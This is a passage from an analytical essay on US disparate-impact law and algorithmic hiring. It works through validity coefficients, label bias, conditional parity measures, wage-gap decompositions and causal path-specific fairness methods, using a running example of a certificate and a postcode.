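Psychologists report the result of a criterion study as a validity coefficient, which is the correlation between the procedure and the criterion. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if one predicts the other perfectly. If the scores in the hiring example are accurate, the certificate's coefficient is

r = (0.608 − 0.192) × √(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.42

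The first bracket is the difference in success rates between people with and without the certificate. The first square root is there because half of the applicants have the certificate, and the second because 40% of all applicants would succeed. The same calculation gives 0.24 for the postcode. The model's score, which combines the two, has a coefficient of 0.47, so adding the postcode predicts success slightly better than using the certificate alone.

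Under the Guidelines, a procedure is generally related to the criterion if the correlation is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, meaning that a correlation that large would arise by chance no more than one time in twenty. In a large dataset, even a very weak correlation can meet this condition. With 2,000 people, a coefficient of about 0.044 is enough, which accounts for only 0.2% of the variation in performance. The Guidelines set no minimum coefficient, but they call for close review where an employer relies on a large sample and a low correlation to justify a large adverse impact.

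What counts as low is less clear, because psychologists disagree about how to adjust the coefficients they observe. An employer usually measures performance only for the people it hired. If it used the score to hire them, most have fairly high scores, and the correlation among them is weaker than it would be among all applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction. If the employer in the example hired everyone on its shortlist and studied only them, it would find a coefficient of 0.38 instead of 0.47. Researchers therefore adjust the observed figure upwards. But if they apply the same adjustment to a study that had no range restriction, they raise a correct 0.47 to about 0.55.

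In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens argued that the field had made this mistake for decades. Researchers who pooled many studies rarely knew how much range restriction each one had. They estimated it mainly from predictive studies and applied the correction to every study, including concurrent studies of employees who had been in their jobs for years and had not been hired using the test. Without that correction, many validity estimates were much lower than those in Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's standard 1998 summary.

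| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that concurrent studies can have substantial range restriction too. Employers may have chosen those employees by methods that correlate with the test, and weak performers may have left. Leaving out the correction then understates how well the test predicts performance. Sackett and his colleagues answered that this indirect restriction is usually small, and that a researcher who doesn't know its size should not borrow a figure from a different kind of study. Both sides agree that some correction is appropriate when the amount of restriction is known. Sackett also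 led a 2024 analysis of studies from this century, which found a still lower figure for cognitive ability, about 0.22 after correction.

This dispute matters for disparate impact because cognitive tests produce some of the largest racial gaps of any selection method. An employer could defend a cognitive test as one of the best predictors available on the 1998 figures, but on the 2022 figures structured interviews predict performance better and have a much smaller gap. The revision also makes the postcode look better than it should, because its coefficient of 0.24 is higher than the revised figure for unstructured interviews, which employers commonly use. The size of the correlation alone would therefore not be a convincing reason to reject the postcode.

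### Whether accuracy proves job-relatedness

A developer chooses a model's weights so that its scores match the recorded outcome as closely as possible, which more or less guarantees that the scores correlate with that outcome. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued that this makes the business necessity defence very easy to satisfy. Courts and the Guidelines accept a practice that predicts success at work, and data mining finds whatever predicts it. The law would therefore tend to approve the correlations a model finds, even where they come from past prejudice or flawed data.

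Pauline Kim, who later co-wrote the reply to the Office of Legal Counsel, made a similar argument in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017). She wrote that if "job related" only means "statistically correlated", asking whether a model built on correlations is job related is tautological. She thought an employer should also have to show that its data are accurate, representative and unbiased, and that the correlation is meaningful. A 2013 article by Don Peck in *The Atlantic* gives an example of a correlation with no obvious meaning. Gild, a company that helped employers find programmers, had found that fans of a particular Japanese manga site tended to write good code.

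The argument about construction is slightly overstated, because fitting a model guarantees a correlation only in the data used to fit it. Suppose an employer has records on 200 employees and 50 facts about each, none of them related to performance. An ordinary regression on those facts will still produce scores with an average correlation of about 0.5 with performance in those records, higher than any of the 2022 figures in the table. On the next 200 employees, the correlation will be around zero. The Guidelines warned in 1978 that such fitting inflates validity, and recommended large samples or cross-validation, in which researchers test the weights on people whose data weren't used to choose them. If the model still predicts well for new people, the features have a real relationship to the recorded outcome.

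But the recorded outcome may be wrong. In machine learning, a label is the outcome a model learns to predict. Label bias is a systematic difference between the label and what it stands for, and it can disadvantage one group. Suppose "success" in the hiring example means a good rating from a supervisor, and most supervisors live in the favoured postcode. An employee's real chance of doing the job well is 60% with the certificate and 20% without it, wherever they live. But supervisors give their neighbours the benefit of the doubt, so people from the favoured postcode get a good rating 10 percentage points more often than they deserve, and everyone else gets one 10 points less often.

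The employer's records and the model would then look exactly as they did before. Cross-validation would not reveal the problem, because the same supervisors would rate the new employees. The postcode's coefficient would still be 0.24 for predicting the ratings, but only 0.03 for predicting real performance. Group A would do the job well 44% of the time and group B 36%, a gap of 8 points. The model would predict 48% and 32%, a gap of 16 points. Nobody could tell from the ratings alone whether people from the favoured postcode were better workers or supervisors just liked them more.

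An employer can make the problem worse by training the model on past hiring decisions. Barocas and Selbst use the example of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which developed a computer program in the 1970s to do the initial screening of applicants. The program matched the admissions staff's decisions 90% to 95% of the time, partly by marking down women and people with names that did not look European, as the staff had done. Under the Guidelines, this kind of accuracy is not criterion-related validity, because a recruiter's decision to interview or hire someone does not measure how well that person works.

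Supervisor ratings are a harder case because they at least concern the work. Under the Guidelines, employers should examine every criterion for factors that would unfairly change one group's results, especially where the groups' measured performance differs. The Guidelines also generally call for a fairness study, which checks whether members of a group do better or worse on the job than their scores suggest. In the example, that study would find nothing wrong if it used the ratings, because the scores match the ratings in both groups. It would detect the bias only if it used a better measure, such as how many of each employee's installations later failed inspection.

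Defenders of predictive models can reply that the models provide what validation has always required, a correlation with a sound measure of performance. Psychologists have long used questionnaires about people's backgrounds, weighting each answer by how well it predicted performance in the past, whether or not they can explain why. Sackett and his colleagues put the validity of these questionnaires at 0.38, higher than that of work samples. The Guidelines do not require an employer to explain why a valid test works. On this view, the objection to machine learning is an objection to criterion-related validation in general.

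This reply is mostly right, but it depends on what counts as "sound", which was also the weak point in *Albemarle*. If an employer can count mistakes or measure output fairly, a model that predicts them for new people has about as good a claim to be job related as a conventional test with the same coefficient. If the only label is someone's impression of who is a good employee, the model's accuracy shows mainly that it has reproduced that impression. Kim's requirement that employers defend their data is sensible, and much of it is already in the Guidelines. Her further demand for a meaningful correlation goes beyond the Guidelines.

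Validation against a sound outcome measure can justify a feature that looks very much like a proxy. *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future* (Aaron Rieke, David Robinson and Harlan Yu, 2014) reports that an analysis for Xerox found that call-centre workers who lived near their workplace stayed in the job longer. Xerox decided not to score applicants on their commute, because neighbourhoods differ in racial makeup and it feared breaking employment law. Length of service is one of the outcomes that the Guidelines let an employer use without a full job analysis, as long as the employer can show why it matters. Xerox might well have been able to validate distance from home, and the employer in the example might validate its postcode feature in the same way. Criterion-related validity therefore can't by itself separate an explanatory feature from a proxy. It shows that a feature predicts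 an outcome, but someone still has to judge whether the feature is an acceptable reason for rejecting people.

### Where the Guidelines stand

The Office of Legal Counsel, whose 2026 opinion would accept almost any rational business reason, also criticizes the validation rules. It counts 34 items of documentation that the Guidelines call essential for a criterion study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, and argues that employers will choose people by race rather than pay to meet these requirements. It further objects that employers have to work out which part of a selection process causes a disparity, although the statute puts that burden on the plaintiff.

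The complaint about cost is old and has some merit. In *Albemarle*, Justice Harry Blackmun warned that applying the EEOC's rules too rigidly could leave employers to choose between an impossibly expensive study and a quota. Lengthy paperwork is a reason to shorten it, but does little to show that employers should need no evidence. The opinion cites *Albemarle* only on the third step of a disparate-impact claim and does not mention the Court's rejection of the company's study. If aptitude tests were presumptively job related, as the lawyers propose, the company would hardly have needed a study.

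The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the professional body for the people who carry out these studies, strongly opposes withdrawing the rules without a replacement. It argues in *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025) that managers would rely instead on their own ideas of merit. It claims that validated procedures can raise productivity by 20% to 50%, and oddly cites Sackett and colleagues' 2022 paper, whose main finding was that the field had overestimated validity. SIOP would accept modernised rules, which seems reasonable because the current text still describes construct validation as "relatively new". It also said in a January 2023 statement that AI-based assessments should meet the same standards as traditional tests.

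The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines through two rules. The first would rescind the interpretive sections, including the standards for validation, and Law360 reported that it had gone to the White House for review. The second would end the duty to keep records of selection rates and validation studies, and Ogletree notes that it still has to go through public comment. DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, reported that on 24 June the White House's regulatory office had extended the existing record-keeping requirements, unchanged, until June 2029.

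Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the EEOC has given almost no reason for the first rule except that the Guidelines predate the Civil Rights Act of 1991. This reason is weak, because the 1991 Act refers to the Supreme Court's earlier decisions, including *Albemarle*, for the meaning of "job related". Even OPM, which has called the Guidelines unlawful, requires federal hiring practices to be job related and based on a sound analysis of the job.

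If the rule takes effect, employers will still have to prove their defence but will lose an officially approved way to do so. Ogletree considers it an open question whether courts will keep treating the validation principles as persuasive. Courts probably will to some extent, because *Albemarle* is older than the 1978 Guidelines and remains binding, and judges will still need a way to tell good studies from bad ones.

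The EEOC voted 2–1 on 28 October to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records, with Kalpana Kotagal dissenting (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Under the guidance, instead of doing a full validation study, employers could screen applicants by the seriousness of the offence, the time since it and the nature of the job, and then usually give anyone they planned to reject a chance to explain. The decision took effect immediately, and the EEOC said it did not revive the policies that the guidance had replaced. An employer whose model uses criminal records now has to work out what counts as job related from court decisions such as *El v. SEPTA*.

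## Disparities explained by a feature

Suppose a court accepts the certificate as job related and rejects the postcode. Someone then has to work out how much of the 16-point gap comes from the certificate. The simplest approach is to compare certificate holders from A with those from B, and then do the same for applicants without one. If A and B have the same chance of reaching the shortlist in each comparison, the difference in the share of each group that holds the certificate accounts for the whole gap.

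### Comparing like with like

Researchers call this condition conditional statistical parity. If E is the explanatory feature, a model meets the condition when, for every value e that E can take,

P(shortlisted | E = e, group A) = P(shortlisted | E = e, group B)

A model can be required to select equal proportions of each group among people with the same value of a feature E. Without E, this requirement is demographic parity. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from bail decisions, where the requirement is that courts detain equal proportions of black and white defendants who have the same number of prior convictions. A model can meet the requirement and still have a large overall gap if the groups differ enough on E. An employer with a business-necessity defence would want this kind of requirement.

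The hiring model does not meet it for the certificate.

| | Shortlisted from A | Shortlisted from B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a certificate | 384 of 600 (64%) | 224 of 400 (56%) | 8 points |
| Without a certificate | 96 of 400 (24%) | 96 of 600 (16%) | 8 points |
| All applicants | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | 16 points |

The 8-point gap that remains at each level comes from the postcode. Having that postcode adds 20 points to a score, and applicants from A are 40 percentage points more likely to have it, which makes an average difference of 0.4 × 20 = 8 points.

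Conditional demographic disparity is a related measure, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), proposed as a standard form of evidence for European courts. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people selected. There is a disparity against B at a given value of E if

B's share of those rejected with E = e > B's share of those selected with E = e

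Among certificate holders, group B makes up 45% of those rejected and 37% of those shortlisted. Among people without a certificate, the figures are 62% and 50%. The differences are 8 and 12 points, even though the gap in shortlisting rates is 8 points both with and without a certificate, because the difference between B's two shares also depends on how many people the employer selects. Wachter and colleagues want judges to see the size of the disparity and interpret it, rather than treat it as a pass or a fail. They also warn that anyone who searches through enough combinations of features will find a disparity somewhere by chance.

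The main illustration is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Most of the difference disappeared once researchers compared men and women who had applied to the same department. One department had 825 male and 108 female applicants and accepted 62% of the men and 82% of the women. Another, with similar numbers of male and female applicants, accepted 6% of the men and 7% of the women. Women had mostly applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

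### Splitting the gap in two

To get a single figure for the explained part of a gap, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), asked what the gap would be if both groups had the same selection rate at each value of the feature:

explained = sum over e of [P(e | A) − P(e | B)] × r(e)

unexplained = total gap − explained

Here r(e) is the average of the two groups' selection rates at value e. In the hiring example, r(e) is 60% for certificate holders and 20% for everyone else, so the explained part is 0.2 × 0.60 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08, or 8 of the 16 percentage points.

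The choice of r(e) can substantially change how much of a gap a feature explains. In an example from Žliobaitė and colleagues, a university has two programmes and 1,000 applicants of each sex. Most women apply to medicine, which accepts 15% of women and 25% of men. Most men apply to computer science, which accepts 35% of women and 45% of men. Overall, 41% of men and 19% of women get in, a gap of 22 points. If r(e) is the average of the male and female rates in each programme, 20% and 40%, programme choice explains 12 points and leaves 10 unexplained. If r(e) is each programme's actual acceptance rate, 17% and 43%, programme choice explains nearly 16 points. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject the second method because discrimination against women, who make up most of medicine's applicants, is part of the reason medicine's rate is low. An analyst using that rate would mistake some of the discrimination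 for high standards.

They use the same averages to correct training data. Within each programme, they relabel some narrowly rejected women as accepted and some narrowly accepted men as rejected, until both sexes have the average acceptance rate. A model trained on the new labels should then reproduce only the explained gap.

Labour economists had used much the same arithmetic since 1973, when Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published what is now the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. They wanted to know how much of a wage gap was due to differences in education, experience and so on. The economist fits a regression of wages on these characteristics for each group, then splits the difference in average wages:

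gap = (average x in A − average x in B) × β + remainder

The coefficient β is the reward for one more unit of the characteristic x, such as a year of schooling. The remainder includes any difference in how employers reward the two groups and the effect of everything the economist did not measure, so it is only a rough estimate of discrimination.

In the hiring example, a certificate raises the chance of being hired by 40 percentage points in both groups, so it explains 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08, or 8 points of the gap, as before. If it added 50 points for A and 30 for B, it would explain 10 points of the gap using A's increase and 6 using B's. Žliobaitė and colleagues' formula would average the two and give 8. Which increase to use depends on how much the certificate would have raised an applicant's chances with a fair employer, and the data do not contain that.

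### Too few controls and too many

If the analyst also controls for postcode, no gap remains, so the certificate and the postcode together explain all 16 points. But nobody has justified using the postcode. When a model does not receive the applicant's group, an employer that controls for all of the model's inputs will always find no remaining gap, however bad the model is, because people with identical inputs get identical scores.

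Omitted-variable bias arises when an analyst leaves out a legitimate factor that differs between groups. If the certificate is justified, the raw gap of 16 points overstates the unjustified disparity by 8 points. Included-variable bias, a term from the law professor Ian Ayres, arises when an analyst controls for a factor that should not count as a justification. Controlling for both features understates the unjustified disparity by 8 points.

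*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) repeats Ayres's example of *Griggs*. If a statistician had compared Duke Power's treatment of black and white applicants after controlling for whether each had a high school diploma, the racial disparity would probably have shrunk. But the smaller disparity would not have been a defence of the diploma requirement, because that requirement was the practice the workers were challenging.

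Analysts therefore need some outside basis for choosing their controls. Žliobaitė and colleagues say that lawyers or experts in the field have to choose the explanatory feature. In US census data, they found that family relationship "explained" much of the income gap between men and women. Two of that variable's values are "husband" and "wife", so it largely records sex. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, warns that conditional parity gives a decision maker a way to game the system.

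Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, suggest a partial check. A company would have to persuade a regulator that business necessity justifies using an input that correlates with a protected trait. The regulator would then test whether the other inputs reveal anything about the trait beyond what the allowed ones do. In the hiring example, 60% of all certificate holders come from A, but 78% of those in the favoured postcode do, so the postcode would fail. The test helps find proxies among inputs that look harmless, but it relies on an earlier decision to allow the certificate, which Chockler and Halpern acknowledge may be challenged in court.

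### Controlling for predicted risk

To avoid choosing features one by one, Jung and colleagues control only for what the features jointly contribute to predicting the outcome that the decision maker legitimately cares about. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps.

1. Estimate each person's risk, meaning the probability of the relevant outcome, from all the available information, including the protected trait.
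2. Compare how often the decision maker acts on members of each group who have the same estimated risk.
3. Check how far the result could change if the decision maker had seen something relevant that the data do not record.

For the second step they fit

log-odds of the decision = θ(group) + g(risk)

where g is a flexible curve and θ is a group's advantage or disadvantage at equal risk. A feature can reduce the measured disparity only as far as it predicts the outcome.

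They tested the method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. A frisk is a search for weapons, so the relevant risk is the chance of finding a weapon.

| Comparison with white people | Odds of a frisk |
|---|---|
| No controls | About 1.7 times |
| Controls for everything recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 times |
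| Controls for the risk of carrying a weapon | About 2 times |

The adjusted disparity is larger than the raw one because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be armed (2.7%, against 1.5% of black people and 1.7% of Hispanic people). The conventional regression gives a much lower figure because it controls for reasons such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some groups but which predicted weapons poorly. The adjusted disparities would remain even if some unrecorded factor had tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

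Frisks suit this method unusually well because they have a single clear purpose and officers record whether they find a weapon. The method is harder to apply to hiring. If the scores in the example are accurate, each applicant's chance of reaching the shortlist equals their chance of success, so controlling for that chance leaves no disparity, and both the postcode and the certificate would pass. But if the postcode only seems to predict success because supervisors were biased, as in the earlier example of label bias, a fairer measure of performance would change the result. An applicant's real chance of success would depend only on the certificate, the 8-point gap would reappear, and applicants from A would have about 1.5 times the shortlisting odds of applicants from B with the same chance of success.

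Risk adjustment is clearly better than controlling for everything, because it shows when an employer gives a feature more weight than its predictive value supports. However, like criterion-related validation, it cannot distinguish an accurate proxy from an explanatory feature.

### When the right feature still misleads

Even an analyst who has picked the right feature can miss discrimination if its effects cancel out. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that shows an advertisement for a software job only to men with high coding scores and women with low ones. Suppose half of each sex has a high score. Half the men and half the women then see the advertisement, so the total gap is zero. Scores are also distributed equally between the sexes, so the explained and unexplained parts of the gap are both zero. But high-scoring women never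 see the advertisement, though they would be good at the job. Averaging the gaps at the two score levels would hide this, while a table of rates at each level would show a gap of 100 percentage points in favour of men among high scorers and an equal gap in favour of women among low scorers.

Real data can contain milder versions of this. In New York, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than equally low-risk black people, but among high-risk people they frisked black people more often. Jung and colleagues point out that whether one group faces a disparate impact relative to the other then depends on how the analyst averages across risk levels, and that there is no settled legal rule for which method to use.

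Conditioning can also produce a false alarm. In another of Dutta and colleagues' examples, a coding test gives one sex, say men, an extra point unrelated to ability. The employer learns applicants' true ability from samples of their code and hires on ability alone. Among people with the same middling test score, the women are able and the men are not, so the employer hires all the women and none of the men. An auditor who conditions on the test score would find a large bias against men, even though the employer ignores sex.

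The feature may itself be a product of discrimination. Suppose that B's applicants hold fewer certificates because the main training college used to turn them away. Conditioning on the certificate would still count 8 points as explained, just as if they had preferred other careers. This may be legally correct if the job requires the skills, since Title VII does not generally hold an employer responsible for a college's admissions. It is harder to accept if the employer ran the college, because the explanation would then be the employer's own earlier discrimination. A table of selection rates can't distinguish these cases, but researchers try to do so by drawing causal pathways.

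### Exempt features

Dutta and colleagues wanted a measure that would flag the advertisement without raising the false alarm. They divide a model's inputs into critical features, whose disparities are exempt, and general features, which the model may use only to the extent that they add no disparity. A coding test might be critical for a safety-critical software job, while a zip code or a reference letter would be general. They assume that someone has already listed the critical features.

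They measure disparity with mutual information, the amount, in bits, that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the hiring example, knowing whether an applicant is on the shortlist provides about 0.019 bits of information about their group. Among people with the same certificate status, it provides about 0.006 bits on average. After controlling for the certificate, less than a third of the disparity remains when measured in bits, but half remains when measured in percentage points. So even the explained share of a gap depends on the units, and it would be hard to explain to a judge what 0.006 bits means.

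The information that remains after conditioning has two components. Unique information is what the decision reveals about group that the critical feature does not. Synergistic information is what the decision and the critical feature reveal only in combination. The false alarm above is entirely synergistic, because the hiring decision alone reveals nothing about sex. Counting only unique information therefore removes the false alarm, but it also misses the advertisement, because knowing only that someone saw it reveals nothing about their sex either.

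Their final measure brings in the background factors, such as ability, that affect the model's inputs but do not depend on group:

non-exempt disparity = min Uni((Z, Uₐ) : (Ŷ, U_b) | X_c)

Z is the protected trait, Ŷ the model's output and X_c the critical features. Uni is unique information, here what the output and the factors in U_b reveal about the trait and the factors in Uₐ beyond what the critical features reveal. The analyst tries every way of dividing the background factors between Uₐ and U_b and takes the smallest result. Including these factors exposes disparities that cancel out. For example, anyone who knows a person's coding ability and whether they saw the advertisement can work out that person's sex.

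The measure is zero if the protected trait has no influence on the output, and it never rises when someone adds a feature to the critical list. It also detects a model that subtracts a clean measure of ability from a biased coding test, leaving only the applicant's sex. But calculating it requires a correct causal model that includes unobserved factors. Dutta and colleagues prove that no measure based on observed data alone can have all six of the properties they want, so in practice they use simpler measures that each fall short in some way.

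The measure's treatment of biased critical features is also open to question. If a coding test gives men an undeserved point and the employer uses the uncorrected score, the measure exempts the resulting disparity because the test is critical. A court applying the validation rules might well question an employer's reliance on a test with a known error in favour of men. And if an employer persuades someone to list every input as critical, the measure is zero for any model.

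### Control variables in court

*Bazemore v. Friday* (1986) is the leading case on which factors a regression must include. North Carolina's agricultural extension service had run separate branches for black and white staff until 1965, and black employees said it still paid them less. Their regression, which controlled for education, length of service and job title, showed that black employees earned $331 a year less than white employees in 1974 and $395 less in 1975. The court of appeals rejected this evidence because it left out other factors, such as differences in pay between counties.

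The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that leaving out a variable normally affects how persuasive a regression is, not whether a court may consider it. A regression does not have to include every measurable factor, although some regressions may be too incomplete to be relevant. The employer had listed many influences on salaries but had not tried to show that accounting for them would eliminate the disparity. An employer that blames omitted-variable bias should therefore expect to run its own regression with the missing variables included.

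*Bazemore* concerned disparate treatment, and it is much less useful for dealing with included-variable bias. The employees' regression controlled for job title, which would have hidden any discrimination in who got the better titles. Lower courts have sometimes discounted regressions that control for factors the employer may itself have biased, such as rank or performance ratings, but they have no settled test for which controls are tainted.

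In a disparate-impact case, the structure of the statute helps answer whether to control for the certificate. A plaintiff who challenges the certificate should not have to control for it at the first step, because the employer has the burden of justifying it at the second. If a court compared the groups as though each had the same proportion of certificate holders, the shortlisting rates would be 44% and 36%. The ratio would rise from 0.67 to 0.82, just above four-fifths, before the employer had produced any evidence that the job requires a certificate.

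## Which causal pathways may carry a disparity

Researchers can also use a causal diagram to split the 16-point gap among the pathways through which group membership affects shortlisting, and then decide which pathways are acceptable. This is closer to the legal defence than choosing a control variable, because a court also has to decide whether an employer may act on a particular reason. But the figures depend on claims about what would have happened to people if they had belonged to the other group, which nobody can observe.

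### Total, direct and indirect effects

Statisticians write these claims as potential outcomes. Let Y be 1 if an applicant reaches the shortlist and 0 if not. Y(A) is the value Y would take if the applicant were in group A, whatever their actual group. E[ ] is the average over all applicants.

total effect = E[Y(A)] − E[Y(B)]

The total effect is the shortlisting rate if every applicant were in A, minus the rate if every applicant were in B. (Whether anyone can sensibly imagine changing a person's race is disputed.) We assume for now that no background factor is linked to both an applicant's group and their certificate or postcode, so the total effect in the hiring example is the whole observed gap, 48% − 32% = 16 points.

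Let M stand for the mediators, here the certificate and the postcode, and M(B) for the values they would take if the applicant were in B.

natural direct effect = E[Y(A, M(B))] − E[Y(B)]

The direct effect is the rate if the employer treated everyone as a member of A while each person kept the certificate and postcode they would have had in B, minus the rate if everyone were in B. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) connects it to a 1996 Seventh Circuit opinion. The court wrote that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way towards an employee of another race if nothing else had differed. The example's model does not receive the applicant's group, so its direct effect is zero. If someone added 0.05 to the score of everyone in A, the direct effect would be 5 points.

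natural indirect effect = E[Y(A)] − E[Y(A, M(B))]

The indirect effect is the rate if everyone were in A, minus the rate if the employer treated everyone as a member of A but they had the certificates and postcodes they would have had in B. In the example it is 16 points. Direct and indirect effects defined this way always add up to the total.

For the certificate, the path-specific effect is

E[Y(T(A), P(B))] − E[Y(T(B), P(B))]

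This is the rate if everyone had the certificate status they would have in A and the postcode they would have in B, minus the rate if both were as in B. The first rate is 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 40% and the second is 32%, so 8 points of the disparity come through the certificate. Changing only the postcode also gives 40%, so the other 8 points come through the postcode.

### Resolving variables and proxies

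None of these formulas shows which routes are acceptable. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) suggests that an analyst can label some variables on the diagram as resolving, meaning that the protected trait influences them in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A model has unresolved discrimination if some route runs from the trait to its output without passing through a resolving variable. In the Berkeley admissions case, department choice would usually count as resolving, so only a direct arrow from sex to admission would be a problem.

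Proxies, in this framework, are limited to variables that the trait influences. A model is free of proxy discrimination if

P(score | do(P = 1)) = P(score | do(P = 0))

In words, scores would have the same distribution whether every applicant were moved into the favoured postcode or out of it. The "do" marks a change imposed from outside. Comparing people who already live in different places would be misleading, because they may differ in other ways. The example's model fails this condition, since moving everyone into the favoured postcode would raise every score by 0.20.

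Suppose the model also used gaps in employment, which nobody had labelled as either a proxy or a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a sceptical view, on which every path from the trait is suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it, and a benevolent view, on which every path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy. Only a sceptic would object to the use of employment gaps. Title VII has elements of both views, because the plaintiff must identify a practice and the employer must then justify it.

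Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that data alone cannot generally show whether a model has unresolved discrimination. They compare two imaginary worlds. In one, group influences a resolving feature, the feature influences the outcome, and the most accurate score is just that feature. In the other, group influences the outcome, the outcome influences a different feature, and the most accurate score is that feature plus an adjustment for group. Both worlds produce the same statistics, but only the score with the adjustment has unresolved discrimination.

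The proof relies on an exact numerical coincidence, and under stronger assumptions the data can sometimes settle the question. The result is also less worrying for an auditor who can read the model's code and check whether it adjusts for group, although the auditor still couldn't learn from the code why B's applicants hold fewer certificates.

### Constraints on pathways

Nabi and Shpitser turn a choice of acceptable routes into a condition on training. Instead of limiting the whole difference in selection rates, the developer limits the effect along the barred routes:

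maximise fit to the data, subject to ε₁ ≤ effect along barred routes ≤ ε₂

The two ε's are the lowest and highest effects the developer will tolerate, and setting both to zero removes the effect. The fitted model describes a "fair world" that is as close to the real one as the condition allows. New applicants still come from the real world, so the method ignores some of what the developer knows about them and averages over the values they might have had in the fair world.

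Nabi and Shpitser used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years. They allowed race to affect the prediction through prior convictions but not directly. An unconstrained model was right 67.8% of the time. In that model, the direct effect of changing a defendant's race from white to black was to multiply the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Holding that figure between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy only slightly, to 66.4%, whereas dropping race from the model reduced it to 64.0%. However, they assumed purely for illustration that using prior convictions is fair. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the permitted pathway would include that discrimination.

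The routes to bar depend on the job, as they do in the statute. In another of their examples, a construction agency may use a strength test even though sex affects the results, but it may not use sex directly or penalise applicants for having children. For an accounting job, the strength test would be indefensible too. The formula they print for the construction example measures the effect through the strength test, which they meant to allow, so a developer who copied it would constrain the wrong route.

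Silvia Chiappa's path-specific counterfactual fairness (2019) applies the same idea to individuals. A decision is fair to a person if changing their group along only the unfair pathways would not have changed the decision. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) illustrates the approach with Berkeley admissions, where a fair predictor would use information about gender only through the applicant's choice of department.

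Individual corrections are much less certain than averages. Suppose an applicant from B holds a certificate, lives outside the favoured postcode and has a score of 0.50. To correct the score, the employer needs to know the chance that this person would live in the favoured postcode if they were in A. The group totals of 70% and 30% are compatible with any average chance from 57% to 100% for such people (though the top of that range is implausible), so the corrected score could be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.70. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) notes that data usually cannot determine such probabilities even when the causal diagram is correct, and calculates bounds instead.

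### The standard fairness model

Drawing every arrow among dozens of inputs is difficult. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, proposed a template called the standard fairness model, in which the analyst only has to sort the variables into four groups: the protected trait, the outcome, the mediators, and the background factors, or confounders. The analyst does not have to know how the mediators affect one another. The observed gap then has three parts:

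gap = direct effect + indirect effect + spurious effect

The spurious effect is the part due to confounders:

spurious effect = [P(Y = 1 | A) − P(Y(A) = 1)] − [P(Y = 1 | B) − P(Y(B) = 1)]

In words, take the rate for the people who are really in A and subtract the rate if everyone were in A. Then do the same for B, and subtract the second result from the first.

Suppose that 75% of A's applicants and 25% of B's grew up in the region with many training centres. Of the people from that region, 70% hold the certificate, compared with 30% of everyone else, whichever group they are in. Overall, 60% of A and 40% of B still hold it. But if every applicant were in A, only half of them would hold a certificate, and the shortlisting rate would be 44% rather than 48%. If every applicant were in B, the rate would be 36% rather than 32%. The spurious effect is (48 − 44) − (32 − 36) = 8 points, and the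 remaining 8 are the indirect effect through the postcode. The spurious effect can still matter legally, because a plaintiff's comparison of selection rates includes all 16 points.

People can disagree about whether a variable is a mediator or a confounder. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, but the hiring example treats postcode as a mediator because it assumes that group affects where people live. Reclassifying postcode as a confounder would change its 8 points from indirect to spurious, even though the data would be the same. *Causal Humility* (2026) similarly warns that researchers with different causal accounts may classify the same variable differently, some as a legitimate mediator and others as a stand-in for disadvantage that has built up over time.

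The direct effect can also be zero despite discrimination, because opposite differences can cancel, as they did with the advertisement for a software job. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company with equal numbers of young and old applicants. The company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women.

### The business necessity set

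The business necessity set is the list of pathways along which a protected trait is allowed to affect the model's output. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) represents it as a yes or no for each pathway. The developer sets the effect along every "no" pathway to zero. Marking every pathway "no" results in demographic parity, while marking every pathway "yes" results in predictive parity, which means that people with the same score succeed equally often in both groups.

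For the hiring example, the set could encode the legal defence as follows.

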